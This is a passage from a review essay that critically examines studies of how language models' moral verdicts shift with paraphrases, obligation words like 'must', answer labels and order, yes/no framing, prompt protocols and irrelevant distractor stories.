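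Spread and flips were positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3 in the body of the paper, though the abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71. In a fitted model, the chance of a flip rises from 15–25% at an entropy of 0.05 to 35–55% at 0.4. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva take this to mean that edits tip ambiguous cases one way or the other.

Chance predicts much of the same pattern. If a language model splits 10 to 5 between two verdicts, two answers to the identical question will differ 44% of the time (2 × 2/3 × 1/3), which is in the middle of the range the fitted model gives for such cases. At an entropy of 0.05, two such answers should differ only about 3% of the time, far below the fitted 15–25%. So the clearest evidence that the edits affect verdicts comes from cases where the language model was steady. Cases where it wavered may be just as sensitive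 to the edits, but the flip rate can't show this because chance alone produces so many flips there.

### "Must", "should" and the word "deontic"

In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) took everyday sentences such as "I put extra protein powder in my daughter's shake after her run" and added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". Unlike a paraphrase, this changes the meaning. They asked models to judge from context and meaning whether each sentence "is deontic", answering 1 or 0. GPT-4o answered yes for 2% of the plain sentences and 98% of the altered ones. On average, models answered yes for 86% of sentences with "must" and 64% of those with "have to".

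Park and colleagues call this a bias, arguing that a father has no duty to add protein powder. They contrast it with the reactions of 100 people, who rated how strongly sentences implied an obligation. Adding "must" raised people's average rating from 1.90 to 3.33 for the everyday sentences and from 3.11 to 4.17 for sentences about people's roles, such as a waitress taking orders politely. GPT-4o's scores, also in the table, jumped from 0.10 to 4.90 on the everyday sentences and from 0.30 to 4.95 on the role sentences.

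The comparison is weaker than it looks. The appendix describes the human scale as running from 1 to 5, which would make a score of 0.10 impossible (the table's caption says 0 to 5). All four of GPT-4o's scores equal exactly five times its share of yes answers, which suggests that nobody asked the model for a rating. If so, the table compares people's graded ratings with a model's yes-or-no answers. The questions also differed, since people judged whether the context implied an obligation and the model judged whether the sentence was deontic. Each person also saw every sentence both with and without "must", which draws attention to the word. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average of 3.33 is slightly above the midpoint, so people leaned a little toward seeing an obligation in sentences like "I must play with the boy's cars". Park and colleagues define the bias as finding an obligation where humans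 find none, but their own raters' scores don't clearly support that description.

A more basic objection is that "yes" may be the correct answer. Linguists call language deontic when it expresses obligation or permission. "I ought to put extra protein powder in my daughter's shake" expresses an obligation, whether or not the speaker has one. On this reading, GPT-4o classified the sentences almost perfectly. It called only 6% of the plain role sentences deontic. These sentences, such as "So I keep samples sealed until testing", describe what somebody does without saying that they have to. It said yes to 98% of the everyday sentences with a negated obligation word such as "must not", which express prohibitions and so are deontic. When the researchers replaced the obligation words with weaker ones such as "want" or "recommend", it said yes to none.

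Other models seem to have understood the question differently. Llama 3.1 8B called 98% of the plain role sentences deontic and Google's Gemma 2 9B called 90% of them deontic, as though the question were about the duty behind the sentence. When capable readers can interpret a question differently, their scores partly measure which interpretation they chose. But the grammatical reading doesn't justify every answer. Park and colleagues point out that "must" in "I must happily attend the pride parade" expresses enthusiasm, and a model that says yes to 98% of the sentences probably isn't distinguishing enthusiasm from obligation.

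### Stricter questions and worked examples

Park and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and tried two other wordings. One asked whether the sentence "is an obligation", and the effect persisted. The other asked whether the sentence "mandates compliance in all cases". With this wording, the effect disappeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the Korean model Exaone, which said yes to almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without an obligation word. Other models still responded to the word. But this wording is too strong, because hardly any ordinary duty holds in all cases. A question such as "Does the speaker really have a duty to do this?" would have tested the claim directly.

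They tested that question more directly with 110 conflict scenarios. In one, a volunteer has promised to help at a food bank, a family emergency calls her out of town, and the model must say whether keeping the commitment is still mandatory. Adding obligation words to these scenarios changed the models' answers little and in no consistent direction. For some models, the effect on the everyday sentences also shrank as the prompts got longer. Both results suggest that an obligation word matters most when the sentence gives the model no other information to use.

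The proposed remedy is to put labeled examples in the prompt and ask for reasoning. The table shows how often models classified the everyday sentences as deontic. The last three columns come from a separate experiment, in which every sentence contained an obligation word.

| Model | No obligation word | Obligation word added | Same, in the remedy experiment | With four examples | With examples and reasoning |
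|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 98% | 62% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 96% | 84% | 58% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 86% | 98% | 33% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 54% | 90% | 35% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1% | 89% | 98% | 36% | 12% |
| Qwen2 7B | 2% | 88% | 94% | 78% | 47% |

The third and fourth columns should roughly agree, since neither condition includes examples. But they differ by 36 points for GPT-4o and by 36 points in the opposite direction for Llama 3.1 8B. Park and colleagues do not explain these differences, and headline figures like 98% are evidently less stable than they look.

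The examples clearly reduced the yes answers, but this may be because they clarified the question. One labels "Parents should bring flowers to a dinner party" as not deontic, and another labels "Employees must follow safety protocols in the laboratory" as deontic. A model can learn from these labels that Park and colleagues use "deontic" to mean binding duties, much as a solved example showed Llama 3.3 70B which side to take on Ross's paradox.

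A fall in yes answers also doesn't show that a model can tell real duties from idle uses of "must". The correct answer for every everyday sentence is no, so a model that became more reluctant to say yes would improve its score without reading the sentences any better. The role sentences partly guard against this, because their correct answer is always yes, and GPT-4o stayed at 97% or above on them. But the researchers used different examples for the two sets. A single positive example of a duty, with no negative example, cut Llama 3.1 8B's share of yes answers on the role sentences from 100% to 3%.

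Park and colleagues found evidence that obligation words strongly change how models classify short sentences. *The Deontic Gap* (2026), which compares how models and people write about duty, goes beyond this evidence by treating it as established that these words bias models' normative judgments.

### Paraphrases that changed little

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, paraphrased whole questions and were much stricter about preserving meaning. Their 285 prompts ask which of two things to deal with first. In one, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in, and whichever the model deals with second stays in the water for another minute. Nine models put the low-risk person or animal first at rates between 7% and 79%, while four human raters always put the object first. Li and colleagues stress that their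 labels record which side faces the greater physical damage, not which choice is morally right.

Li and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash paraphrase each prompt once, telling it to keep the facts, the numbers and the order of the two options. Two other models then checked that each paraphrase preserved the original's meaning and constraints, was in natural English, and really changed the wording. The researchers dropped the item if either model found a problem on any point. They read 50 of the remaining 262 prompts and found no change of meaning. Requiring a real change in wording is sensible, since a paraphrase that barely differs from the original will make any model look robust.

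Four of the nine models then answered each paraphrase four times. The rate of choosing the person or animal went from 14.7% to 11.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 17.4% to 19.5% for GLM 5.3 Flash, from 16.7% to 15.7% for Kimi K3, and from 78.6% to 73.0% for Jev 1.13, a model built for structured decisions. The 95% confidence interval for each change includes zero. Kimi K3's interval runs from −5.6 to +3.8 points, which is good evidence against a large effect. Jev's runs from −22 to +10 points, so the test could have missed a large change. Li and colleagues say the result applies only to the rewrites they tested.

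These figures also differ from a flip rate because they show only whether paraphrasing pushes a model's choices in one direction, and flips in opposite directions cancel out. If 10% of the answers moved toward the dog and 10% moved toward the e-book reader, the total would stay the same. Answers often changed even without paraphrasing. When Li and colleagues asked the identical question four times, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi each gave conflicting answers on more than a third of the original prompts. A flip rate on these prompts would have mostly measured this inconsistency.

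In another experiment in the study, the models first generated statements about how much risk each side faced, and Li and colleagues reworded those statements before asking the models to choose a side. The open model dots3-note-prev chose the side in greater danger 97.1% of the time with the original statements, 91.4% with the paraphrase, and 81.5% when the researchers removed the conclusion about risk. Rewording therefore had some effect, but less than removing the conclusion.

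Clinical ethics cases give a similar result. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with paraphrases at five levels of intensity. Mean flip rates stayed below 9% at every level, against 3% when the researchers repeated the identical case, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 3% is probably too low, because each repeated answer was compared with a majority that included it. Reversing the ethical valence of a case raised the flip rate sharply, so the models did respond to changes in the text that mattered ethically. In a similar control, Li and colleagues rewrote ten scenes so that the living subject was the one in danger, for example with a cat falling toward a stone courtyard, and every model chose the side in greater danger at least 85% of the time.

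*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five model families each gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten paraphrase pairs, though ten pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Clear cases and contested ones

Part of the gap between these studies comes from the number of answers a model can choose from. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models five verdicts, while Li and colleagues gave them two. With five, a model can change its verdict without changing whether it blames the storyteller. Counting only the flips that change whether the storyteller is at fault lowers the rate for retellings from 24.3% to about 13%. Li and colleagues and the clinical study also tested models that were about a year newer.

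The cases also differ in how contested they are. Li and colleagues kept a scene only if at least four of five reviewers agreed on which side faced the greater damage. People post on the forum because they and the other party disagree, and the four models there agreed with each other on only 70.8% of posts. A small push can change the verdict in a close case. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which studies how models respond when a user disagrees with them, found that a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions near a model's decision boundary than on questions it was certain about. But disagreement from a user is not a paraphrase, and questions the models were certain about still accounted for about half of the total effect in the most affected models.

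Park and colleagues found the opposite. They also added obligation words to two sets of moral scenarios, one with clear cases and one with ambiguous ones, and the words had more effect on the clear cases. They suggest that the ambiguous scenarios contain more detail, which dilutes the words' influence. Another possible explanation is that "must" changes a sentence's meaning, so it can change the answer to a question about that sentence however clear the case is. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning can only change the answer if the model was already close to switching, so its effect should appear mainly in contested cases.

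## Changing the answer format: option order, labels and yes/no questions

Testers can also keep a case the same and change only how the model has to answer. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder asked models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Huang, whose study builds on theirs, reports that the models too often said yes to both questions or no to both. People's answers also shift with the framing of a question, but the models' answers shifted far more and did so consistently from one run to the next.

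Huang put question pairs in the style of that study to three newer models. In each pair, saying yes to one question means taking the opposite course of action from saying yes to the other. With thinking mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said no to both questions 86 percentage points more often than it said yes to both. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap was 58 points. A model that says no to both has rejected the only two courses on offer, so a tester can't tell from its answers which one it favors.

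### "Case 1" and "Case 2"

Relabeling the answer options can reverse a model's apparent moral preferences. The Moral Machine experiment asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In 2024 Kazuhiro Takemoto put similar scenarios to language models, labeling the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2". He reported that most models shared the human preference for saving people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) reproduced his results for Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, on 50,000 scenarios. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

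That reversal was odd, because a model that always picks (B) shouldn't appear to prefer anything if each kind of victim appears equally often under both labels. Oh and Demberg found that they didn't. In Takemoto's scenarios, choosing Case 1 favored pets over people, the larger group, the old and the male, each about 75% of the time. In all 24,831 scenarios that set passengers against pedestrians, the two groups had the same labels. A model could therefore seem to have a whole set of values because it leaned toward one label.

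Oh and Demberg rebuilt the scenarios so that each attribute appeared equally often in both positions. On the new set, two versions of the open model OLMo chose Case 2 in 99% and 96% of scenarios and showed almost no preference on many dimensions. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still had fairly consistent preferences on several dimensions, though many differed from those Takemoto had reported.

They also measured how often a model's answer changed when only the presentation changed. The table gives some of their results for the balanced scenarios.

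| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels become (A) and (B) | 53.2% | 38.3% | 36.4% | 19.8% |
| The two labels trade places | 65.0% | 10.0% | 38.8% | 36.7% |
| The two scenarios trade places | 51.7% | 78.2% | 43.1% | 19.3% |
| Double bars separate the sections | 25.4% | 11.5% | 28.2% | 10.9% |
| "Better for you" replaces "better for autonomous driving" | 14.5% | 10.7% | 36.0% | 13.9% |

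Mistral 7B's results are what we would expect from a model that chooses by position. Swapping the labels hardly affected its answers, while swapping the scenarios changed 78% of them. Llama 3.1 70B changed its answers more often when "Case 2" came above "Case 1" than when the scenarios were swapped, so it seems to have had trouble with the unusual label order. The table doesn't show how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. The models ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some of the 11% for double bars may be random variation, but the larger figures are hard to explain that way.

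Oh and Demberg conclude that the earlier findings about models' moral preferences cannot be upheld, and their evidence is strong for the smaller models. Their conclusion that Llama 2 7B lacks moral reasoning ability in these scenarios is harder to establish, because if a model chooses its answers by label, those answers don't show how it would reason without labels. Llama 3.1 70B kept about 81% of its answers when the order of the scenarios was swapped, so it must have been responding largely to their content.

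### Separating a stance from a pull

Balancing the order of the options keeps a preference for one position from being mistaken for a value, but it doesn't show what the model prefers. A model that favors "yes" in a yes/no question could be favoring the word, its place in the instruction or the verdict it expresses. Huang (2026) tries to separate these.

The ten models, in the 23 configurations, come from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. They gave 1,353,104 answers, each in a fresh conversation at temperature 1. The questions vary, but the 20 stories, all well-known moral dilemmas, stay the same. The main panel uses 18 of them, because some models refused to answer the other two, which are about a vet. Each dilemma offers a choice between a cost-benefit action, which breaks a moral rule or harms someone for the greater good, and an action that keeps to the rule.

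Huang first estimates a model's stance, the position it takes once the effects of answer format are cancelled out, without asking yes/no questions. The model rates how acceptable the cost-benefit course is and, in a separate conversation, how acceptable it is to follow the rule instead. The stance, θ, is the first rating minus the second, with both converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A model that gives 7 out of 10 to the cost-benefit course and 3 to the rule has a θ of 0.4. The full measure averages over 24 versions of the rating question, which vary the wording, the scale and its direction. The versions disagree by 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. That disagreement is considerable, but the distortions in the yes/no answers run as high as 0.9.

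For the yes/no questions, let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the cost-benefit course when a "yes" endorses it ("Do you approve?"), and p₋ the probability that it does so when a "no" endorses it ("Do you oppose?"). Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here z estimates the stance and b measures the effect of the format. Suppose a model says yes to "Do you approve?" 90% of the time, and no to "Do you oppose?" only 30% of the time. Then p₊ is 0.9, p₋ is 0.3, z is 0.2 and b is 0.6. A tester would report 90% approval after asking only the first question, but 70% opposition after asking only the second. Together, the two questions suggest a mild lean toward the cost-benefit course, with average endorsement of 60% (the mean of 90% and 30%), and a strong tendency to answer "yes".

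More simply, b measures how far a model's rate of answering yes departs from one half, on a scale from −1 to 1. A coherent model answers yes to exactly half of these questions, whatever its judgment of the case, because a yes to one goes with a no to the other. The model in the example answers yes 80% of the time, and doubling that share and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, which is b.

### Position, word and verdict

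The usual instruction is "Answer ONLY with yes or no." Huang also used versions that print "no" first. If b changes when the order changes, part of b comes from position. The position effect is half the difference between the two values of b, and the word effect, which remains after the order is balanced, is half their sum.

Sonnet 4.5 with thinking mode off had the largest apparent bias of the 23 configurations, with b = −0.91 when "yes" came first. It said yes about 5% of the time. The word effect was −0.70 and the position effect −0.21, so b must have been about −0.49 when "no" came first. For Haiku 4.5, the same calculation gives −0.74 when "yes" came first and about −0.07 when "no" came first, so a test that used only the second order would have found almost no bias.

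To test whether models favor a word or the verdict it expresses, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with letters. The model answers "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the reverse. Each question has eight versions, which combine two verbs (approve and oppose), two letter assignments and two printed orders. Across the eight, each letter means yes as often as it means no, and each is printed first equally often. A coherent model should give the affirmative verdict half the time. Huang calls any excess verdict attachment, a pull toward the affirmative verdict regardless of the word, label or position that expresses it.

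| Model, thinking off | Apparent bias, "yes" first | Word | Position | Bias with "no" first | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.42 |

The "no first" column and Luna's position effect follow from the other figures by arithmetic and carry some rounding error.

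Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 lost nearly all of their tendency to reject when letters replaced the words "yes" and "no", so the tendency had come from a preference for a particular word and a particular position in the sentence. But with letters, Sonnet 4.5 picked B about 70% of the time, whatever B stood for, much as Llama 2 7B had favored (B) in the driving scenarios.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna showed the opposite pattern. It would pass an ordinary yes/no check, since its apparent bias was small enough to be chance. When the answers were labelled with letters, it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time. This bias also appeared with digits, plus and minus signs and other labels, at every reasoning setting. Huang concludes that a balanced yes/no test passes exactly the models whose largest bias it cannot detect.

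That conclusion doesn't quite follow. "Yes" is the affirmative verdict in a yes/no question, so a model biased toward that verdict should say yes too often there as well. But Luna said yes 48% or 49% of the time once the order was balanced. Perhaps it also has a bias toward the word "no" that cancels the first one. Or perhaps the first bias arises only when Luna has to translate its verdict into a code, in which case the yes/no test had no bias to detect.

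Another check in Huang's supplement also weakens the finding. It replaces "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" with full questions about the two opposite courses, like the pairs at the start of this section. Luna's verdict attachment dropped from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters and from +0.38 to +0.07 with digits, and the intervals for both new values include zero. Luna instead showed a pull toward the word "no", with the word effect moving from −0.03 to −0.29. Huang therefore limits the headline figure to the approve/oppose wording. Sonnet 4.5's pull toward "no" grew under the same change, from −0.70 to −0.85, so the word effect is better established than verdict attachment.

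The Sonnet 4.5 figures have a different weakness. Huang could decode complete sets of answers for only 43% of the planned yes/no comparisons, and the near-zero verdict attachment rests on 11 dilemmas. Randomness does not explain Sonnet 4.5's bias, however, because 98.8% of its answers matched when Huang sent it identical prompts two weeks apart. For Luna, 85.6% matched.

A model that answers no to both "approve" and "oppose" may be undecided, which would make the double no reasonable. Huang grants that forced yes/no answers cannot fully rule this out but gives evidence against it. The best evidence is a comparison between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting. Sonnet 4.5 was close to undecided on all 18 dilemmas, and GPT-5.4-mini on 17 of them. If indecision produced the double no, both models should show it, but GPT-5.4-mini's word effect was only −0.03.

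### Why clear cases hide the bias

A format can only tip a verdict that is close to tipping. Huang describes this with a logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

The model's susceptibility, m, is how far the format shifts its effective stance. The parameter s measures how gradually the model moves from rejecting to endorsing as its stance changes. When s is small, the model switches abruptly. Every row of the table uses m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, so the model's susceptibility is constant.

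| Stance θ | p₊ | p₋ | Pull b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

When the model is torn, with a stance of 0, its answer depends heavily on the format. The shifted values are (0 + 0.2)/0.1 = 2 and (0 − 0.2)/0.1 = −2, which the curve turns into an 88% and a 12% chance of endorsing the course. When the stance is 0.8, the shifted values are 10 and 6, and the model endorses the course almost every time in either format. A test made up of clear cases would therefore make this model look robust to changes of format.

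A b near zero can therefore have different causes, and Huang finds examples. GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting had an estimated m of −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09. Many of its stances were near zero, so a large susceptibility would probably have shown up. Gemini 3 Flash also had small average biases, but only three of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it, and the fitted curves suggest two sizable pulls in opposite directions, toward "no" and toward whichever option comes first. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning switched so abruptly (s = 0.03) that the data provide little evidence about its susceptibility.

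One test of the curve gave mixed results. Huang fitted m and s for Haiku 4.5 on the original dilemmas, then predicted its average biases on ten new ones before decoding any of the new yes/no answers. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the actual one −0.49, while the predicted position effect was −0.37 and the actual one −0.32. But predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, so errors in different directions must have partly cancelled in the averages. For position, assuming that the new average would equal the old one gave a better prediction than the curve did. The general idea that bias is greatest in close cases does not depend on these details, and it fits the finding that paraphrases and retellings affected contested stories more than clear ones.

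### Answering in free text

Testers can avoid any problems caused by answer codes, such as yes, no or a letter, by having models answer in their own words. Huang told models to state the single course of action they would take, without using any of these codes. A separate model then recorded which course the model had chosen, or that it had made no clear commitment.

Judges from two model families each read all 23,035 such answers, which came from 21 of the 23 configurations. Both judges found a clear commitment in 97.5%. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored (kappa = 0.985), and where both found a commitment, they never recorded opposite ones. Reordering or renaming the judges' own options flipped no committed verdict. Huang also read 120 hard cases without seeing the judges' labels. Almost all the disagreements were about whether an answer committed to anything, and only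 one was about which course it chose.

This is good evidence that the judges read the answers correctly, but it doesn't show whether the answers reveal a stable stance. To test that, Huang compares the free-text results with the ratings and with the balanced yes/no answers. The typical correlation across dilemmas was 0.87 in both comparisons, so the three methods rank the dilemmas in much the same way. But the correlation wouldn't change if free text made a model more favorable to the cost-benefit course by the same amount in every dilemma.

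Huang removed the answer code but still demanded a verdict. One of the prompts begins "You must decide," which helps explain why so few answers avoided a commitment.

### Eighteen dilemmas from twelve stories

Most of the more than one million answers come from repeated questions about the same few dilemmas. This repetition shows precisely how a model answers those dilemmas, but much less about how it would answer others. Huang therefore bases the confidence intervals on variation between dilemmas, of which there are at most 18 for each comparison.

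Even 18 overstates the number of independent dilemmas, because several are versions of one another. Three concern the same endowment, and four other stories appear twice, once framed as an action and once as an omission, which leaves 12 separate stories. If related versions produce similar biases, as seems likely, intervals that treat them as independent are too narrow. Huang's simulation suggests the intervals are somewhat narrow anyway, since those meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so about 90% of the time on average, and 63% in the worst case.

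Across the panel, 139 of the 276 estimated biases had intervals that excluded zero. Chance alone would produce about 14, so format bias clearly exists. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one bias larger than 0.05. The other three, both Gemini models and GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, had no bias above 0.06. The evidence that most configurations are biased is therefore stronger than the evidence that all of them are.

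The paired stories also vary action and omission framing, which falls somewhere between format and content. Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so a model that changes its verdict between the two versions may be responding to a moral difference. On Huang's ratings, all 23 configurations were more favorable to the cost-benefit course in the omission version of the assisted suicide story than in the action version. The median difference was 0.22, and Sonnet 4.6 with thinking off moved from 0.30 to 0.59. In a story about a ransom, no configuration moved by more than 0.16, which is within the ordinary disagreement between rating questions. In a third story, about medicine, some models moved one way and some the other. Four pairs are too few to generalize from, but they give no sign of a uniform preference for omission across stories.

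### When the instructions move

Huang varied the answer format within one short question. In everyday use, the instructions around the question vary too. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this with 1,200 of their Reddit posts, 100 unedited and the rest altered in the ways described earlier. Their usual protocol asked for a verdict and then an explanation. They compared it with one that asked for the explanation first, one that moved the instructions into the system message (a separate text that sets up the model's role before the user writes anything) and one that gave no instructions. The same four models judged every post.

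The 67.6% agreement reported earlier covers the structured formats on all 1,200 posts. The results below cover the 100 unedited posts, where only the protocol differed.

| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in the system message | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
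| Average | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

The figures show the share of verdicts that changed from the verdict-first format. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when the researchers repeated an identical question, yet it changed 39% of its verdicts when they moved the instructions to the system message. A model's consistency under one protocol is evidently a poor guide to how it behaves under another.

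The paper also states that only 35.7% of cases got the same verdict under "all three protocols". These protocols must include the version without instructions, which is a much bigger change than moving a paragraph. If they were the three structured formats, which agree in pairs 67.6% of the time on average, all three would agree in at least 51% of cases.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the protocol matters more than any other factor they tested, but their evidence is weaker for the structured formats. The average flip rates for these formats, about 23%, are no higher than the 24.3% for retold stories, and the two figures come from different mixtures of cases. The researchers chose the 1,200 posts so that GPT-4.1's original verdicts divided evenly among four kinds. This sample therefore has a smaller share of the steadiest verdicts, those that blame only the other party, than the full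 collection does, so almost any change will flip more of its verdicts. For the same reason, the 8.3% noise floor from the full collection is probably too low for this sample.

The wording of the instructions also changed, along with their position. The system message defines the verdicts more briefly than the original prompt does. For retold posts, the labels differ too, with one format using "InTheWrong" where another uses "At_Fault". Some of the disagreement may come from these differences in wording.

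### Blame without a forced choice

Giving the model only the story, with no instructions on how to reply, had the largest effect. The models blamed the storyteller alone in 38.2% of cases under the verdict-first format, but in only 9.2% without instructions. Of the free replies to unedited posts, 21.0% gave no verdict, compared with 2.0% when the instructions were in the system message. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the free replies as mostly supportive, with practical advice and softened judgments.

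To count verdicts in free replies, someone has to decide what each reply means, and here the measurement is shaky. Even the two human coders mentioned earlier agreed on only 66.1% of replies, and the model that coded the full set did worse. On the 59 distinct replies used to check it, it matched one person 47.5% of the time and the other 55.9%. It found no verdict in 40% of the replies in the check, where the human coders found none in 15% to 19%. (The paper is also inconsistent about which model this was. The methods section names GPT-4.1-mini, and a note to the results table names Gemini.)

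Coding errors of that kind probably don't account for the whole drop in blame. Even if all of the 21.0% of replies coded as having no verdict really blamed the storyteller, the share blaming the storyteller would rise only from 9.2% to about 30%, still below 38.2%. The coding model also agreed much better with the human coders on the simpler question of whether the storyteller was at fault at all (kappa between 0.79 and 0.90). On that question, removing the instructions cleared the storyteller in 775 cases and newly blamed the storyteller in 100, so the direction of the effect is clear, though its exact size is uncertain.

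Neither set of verdicts is necessarily the model's real opinion. The structured prompt tells the model that it is a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas and makes it choose a label. The bare story reads like a message from somebody who is upset, and a tactful person might also avoid blaming the writer. The first prompt may therefore elicit a judgment about who was at fault, and the second a decision about what to say to the person asking. If so, a benchmark that uses only the structured prompt measures judgments of fault, but people who paste their own story into a chatbot usually get the other kind of answer.

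## Adding details that should not matter

People who describe a quarrel to a chatbot usually include details that don't bear on the verdict, such as the weather, the kind of day they were having and what their friends think. Adding one line of trivia has little effect. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, surface edits, including such one-line additions, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, close to the rate at which a model's own verdicts on the same case differ. Longer or more emotional additions sometimes had a much larger effect.

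### An unpleasant story before the question

Psychologists have reported that people behave more helpfully near a pleasant smell, such as cinnamon rolls, and less helpfully near a noisy lawnmower. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in language models. They took ten unpleasant, ten neutral and ten pleasant texts from a database of short everyday narratives that people had rated for pleasantness. They excluded stories with a moral lesson and extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from ordinary duties. Then they rewrote the texts in the second person. In an unpleasant one, you are waiting at a train station when a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve. In a neutral one you brush out an elaborate hairdo, and in a pleasant one you have a slow Saturday breakfast.

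Each story came before a moral scenario, joined to it by the word "Later". The scenarios came from MoralChoice, a set of 687 clear cases (such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run) and 680 dilemmas. Human annotators had marked which of ten common moral rules, such as "Do not kill", each action breaks. The model chose between two actions labeled A and B. Shaw and colleagues read the probability of each letter directly from the model, so the randomness of sampling doesn't affect the results. They used both orders of the options and calculated how much of the probability went to the action that follows the rule:

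share = p(follows the rule) / (p(follows the rule) + p(breaks the rule))

The table gives the average share on the clear cases.

| Model | No story | Pleasant story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

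Shaw and colleagues' headline result, that distractors can shift moral judgments by over 30% even in unambiguous scenarios, comes from Llama 3.2 3B. The model's share in the table falls by 29.7 percentage points with an unpleasant story, or 31% of its starting value. But a neutral story lowered it by 20.5 points and a pleasant story by slightly more, so over two thirds of the fall has nothing to do with unpleasantness. The stories average 941 characters, while the MoralChoice scenarios are a sentence long, so the added length alone may have kept a very small model from processing the question properly.

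A model that lost track of the case would also look immoral on this measure. Shaw and colleagues average over both orders of the answers, so a model that ignored the case and always answered "A" would score 50%. Llama may have shifted toward a favorite letter, as Llama 2 7B did in the driving scenarios, rather than toward worse conduct. Separate results for each order would show which of these happened.

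The results for Qwen3 4B are better evidence that mood matters. The neutral and pleasant stories raised its share slightly, while the unpleasant ones lowered it by 11.9 points. The unpleasant stories lowered the share for GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, by 1.1 points.

On the dilemmas, no model's average fell by more than 5 points, which is surprising because many other studies found that answers changed most in contested cases. Averaging over the rules may hide larger shifts. Suppose one action keeps a promise but causes pain, and the other breaks the promise but avoids the pain. If the model shifts 10 points toward keeping the promise, its share rises by 10 points for the rule about promises and falls by 10 for the rule about pain, so much of the shift cancels out in the average.

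Shaw and colleagues also told the models to ignore morally irrelevant context. They found no consistent improvement and suggest that the biases are deeply embedded. The results for Llama and Gemma, which got slightly worse, fit that explanation, but those for Qwen3 4B do not. It had shown the clearest effect of mood, and the instruction reduced its fall after an unpleasant story from 11.9 points to 1.8.

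The stories may also be relevant to the question. The prompt asks "Which of the following would you do?", and in the story a stranger has just grabbed "you". If unpleasant experiences make people less helpful, a model predicting what this person would do should lower its estimate that they would help. In one example of its written-out reasoning, Qwen3 4B wrote that an earlier experience might have left the user in a bad mood and might influence the decision. Shaw and colleagues similarly observe that the models frame the choice as what someone is likely to do. Asking "What should you do?" would have ruled out this reading.

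The tiny p-values are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the statistical tests allow for variation between scenarios but not between stories, and there are only ten stories of each kind. A different set of ten unpleasant stories might have a larger or smaller effect.

### Judging somebody else after a bad day

In a second experiment, the story had no plausible bearing on the answer. Shaw and colleagues took 500 everyday situations from Norm Bank, a large collection of ordinary people's moral judgments, and asked the model whether each action was wrong. It could answer good, acceptable or wrong. The story was now in the system message, so the unpleasant experience was attributed to the model, not to the person whose action it was judging.

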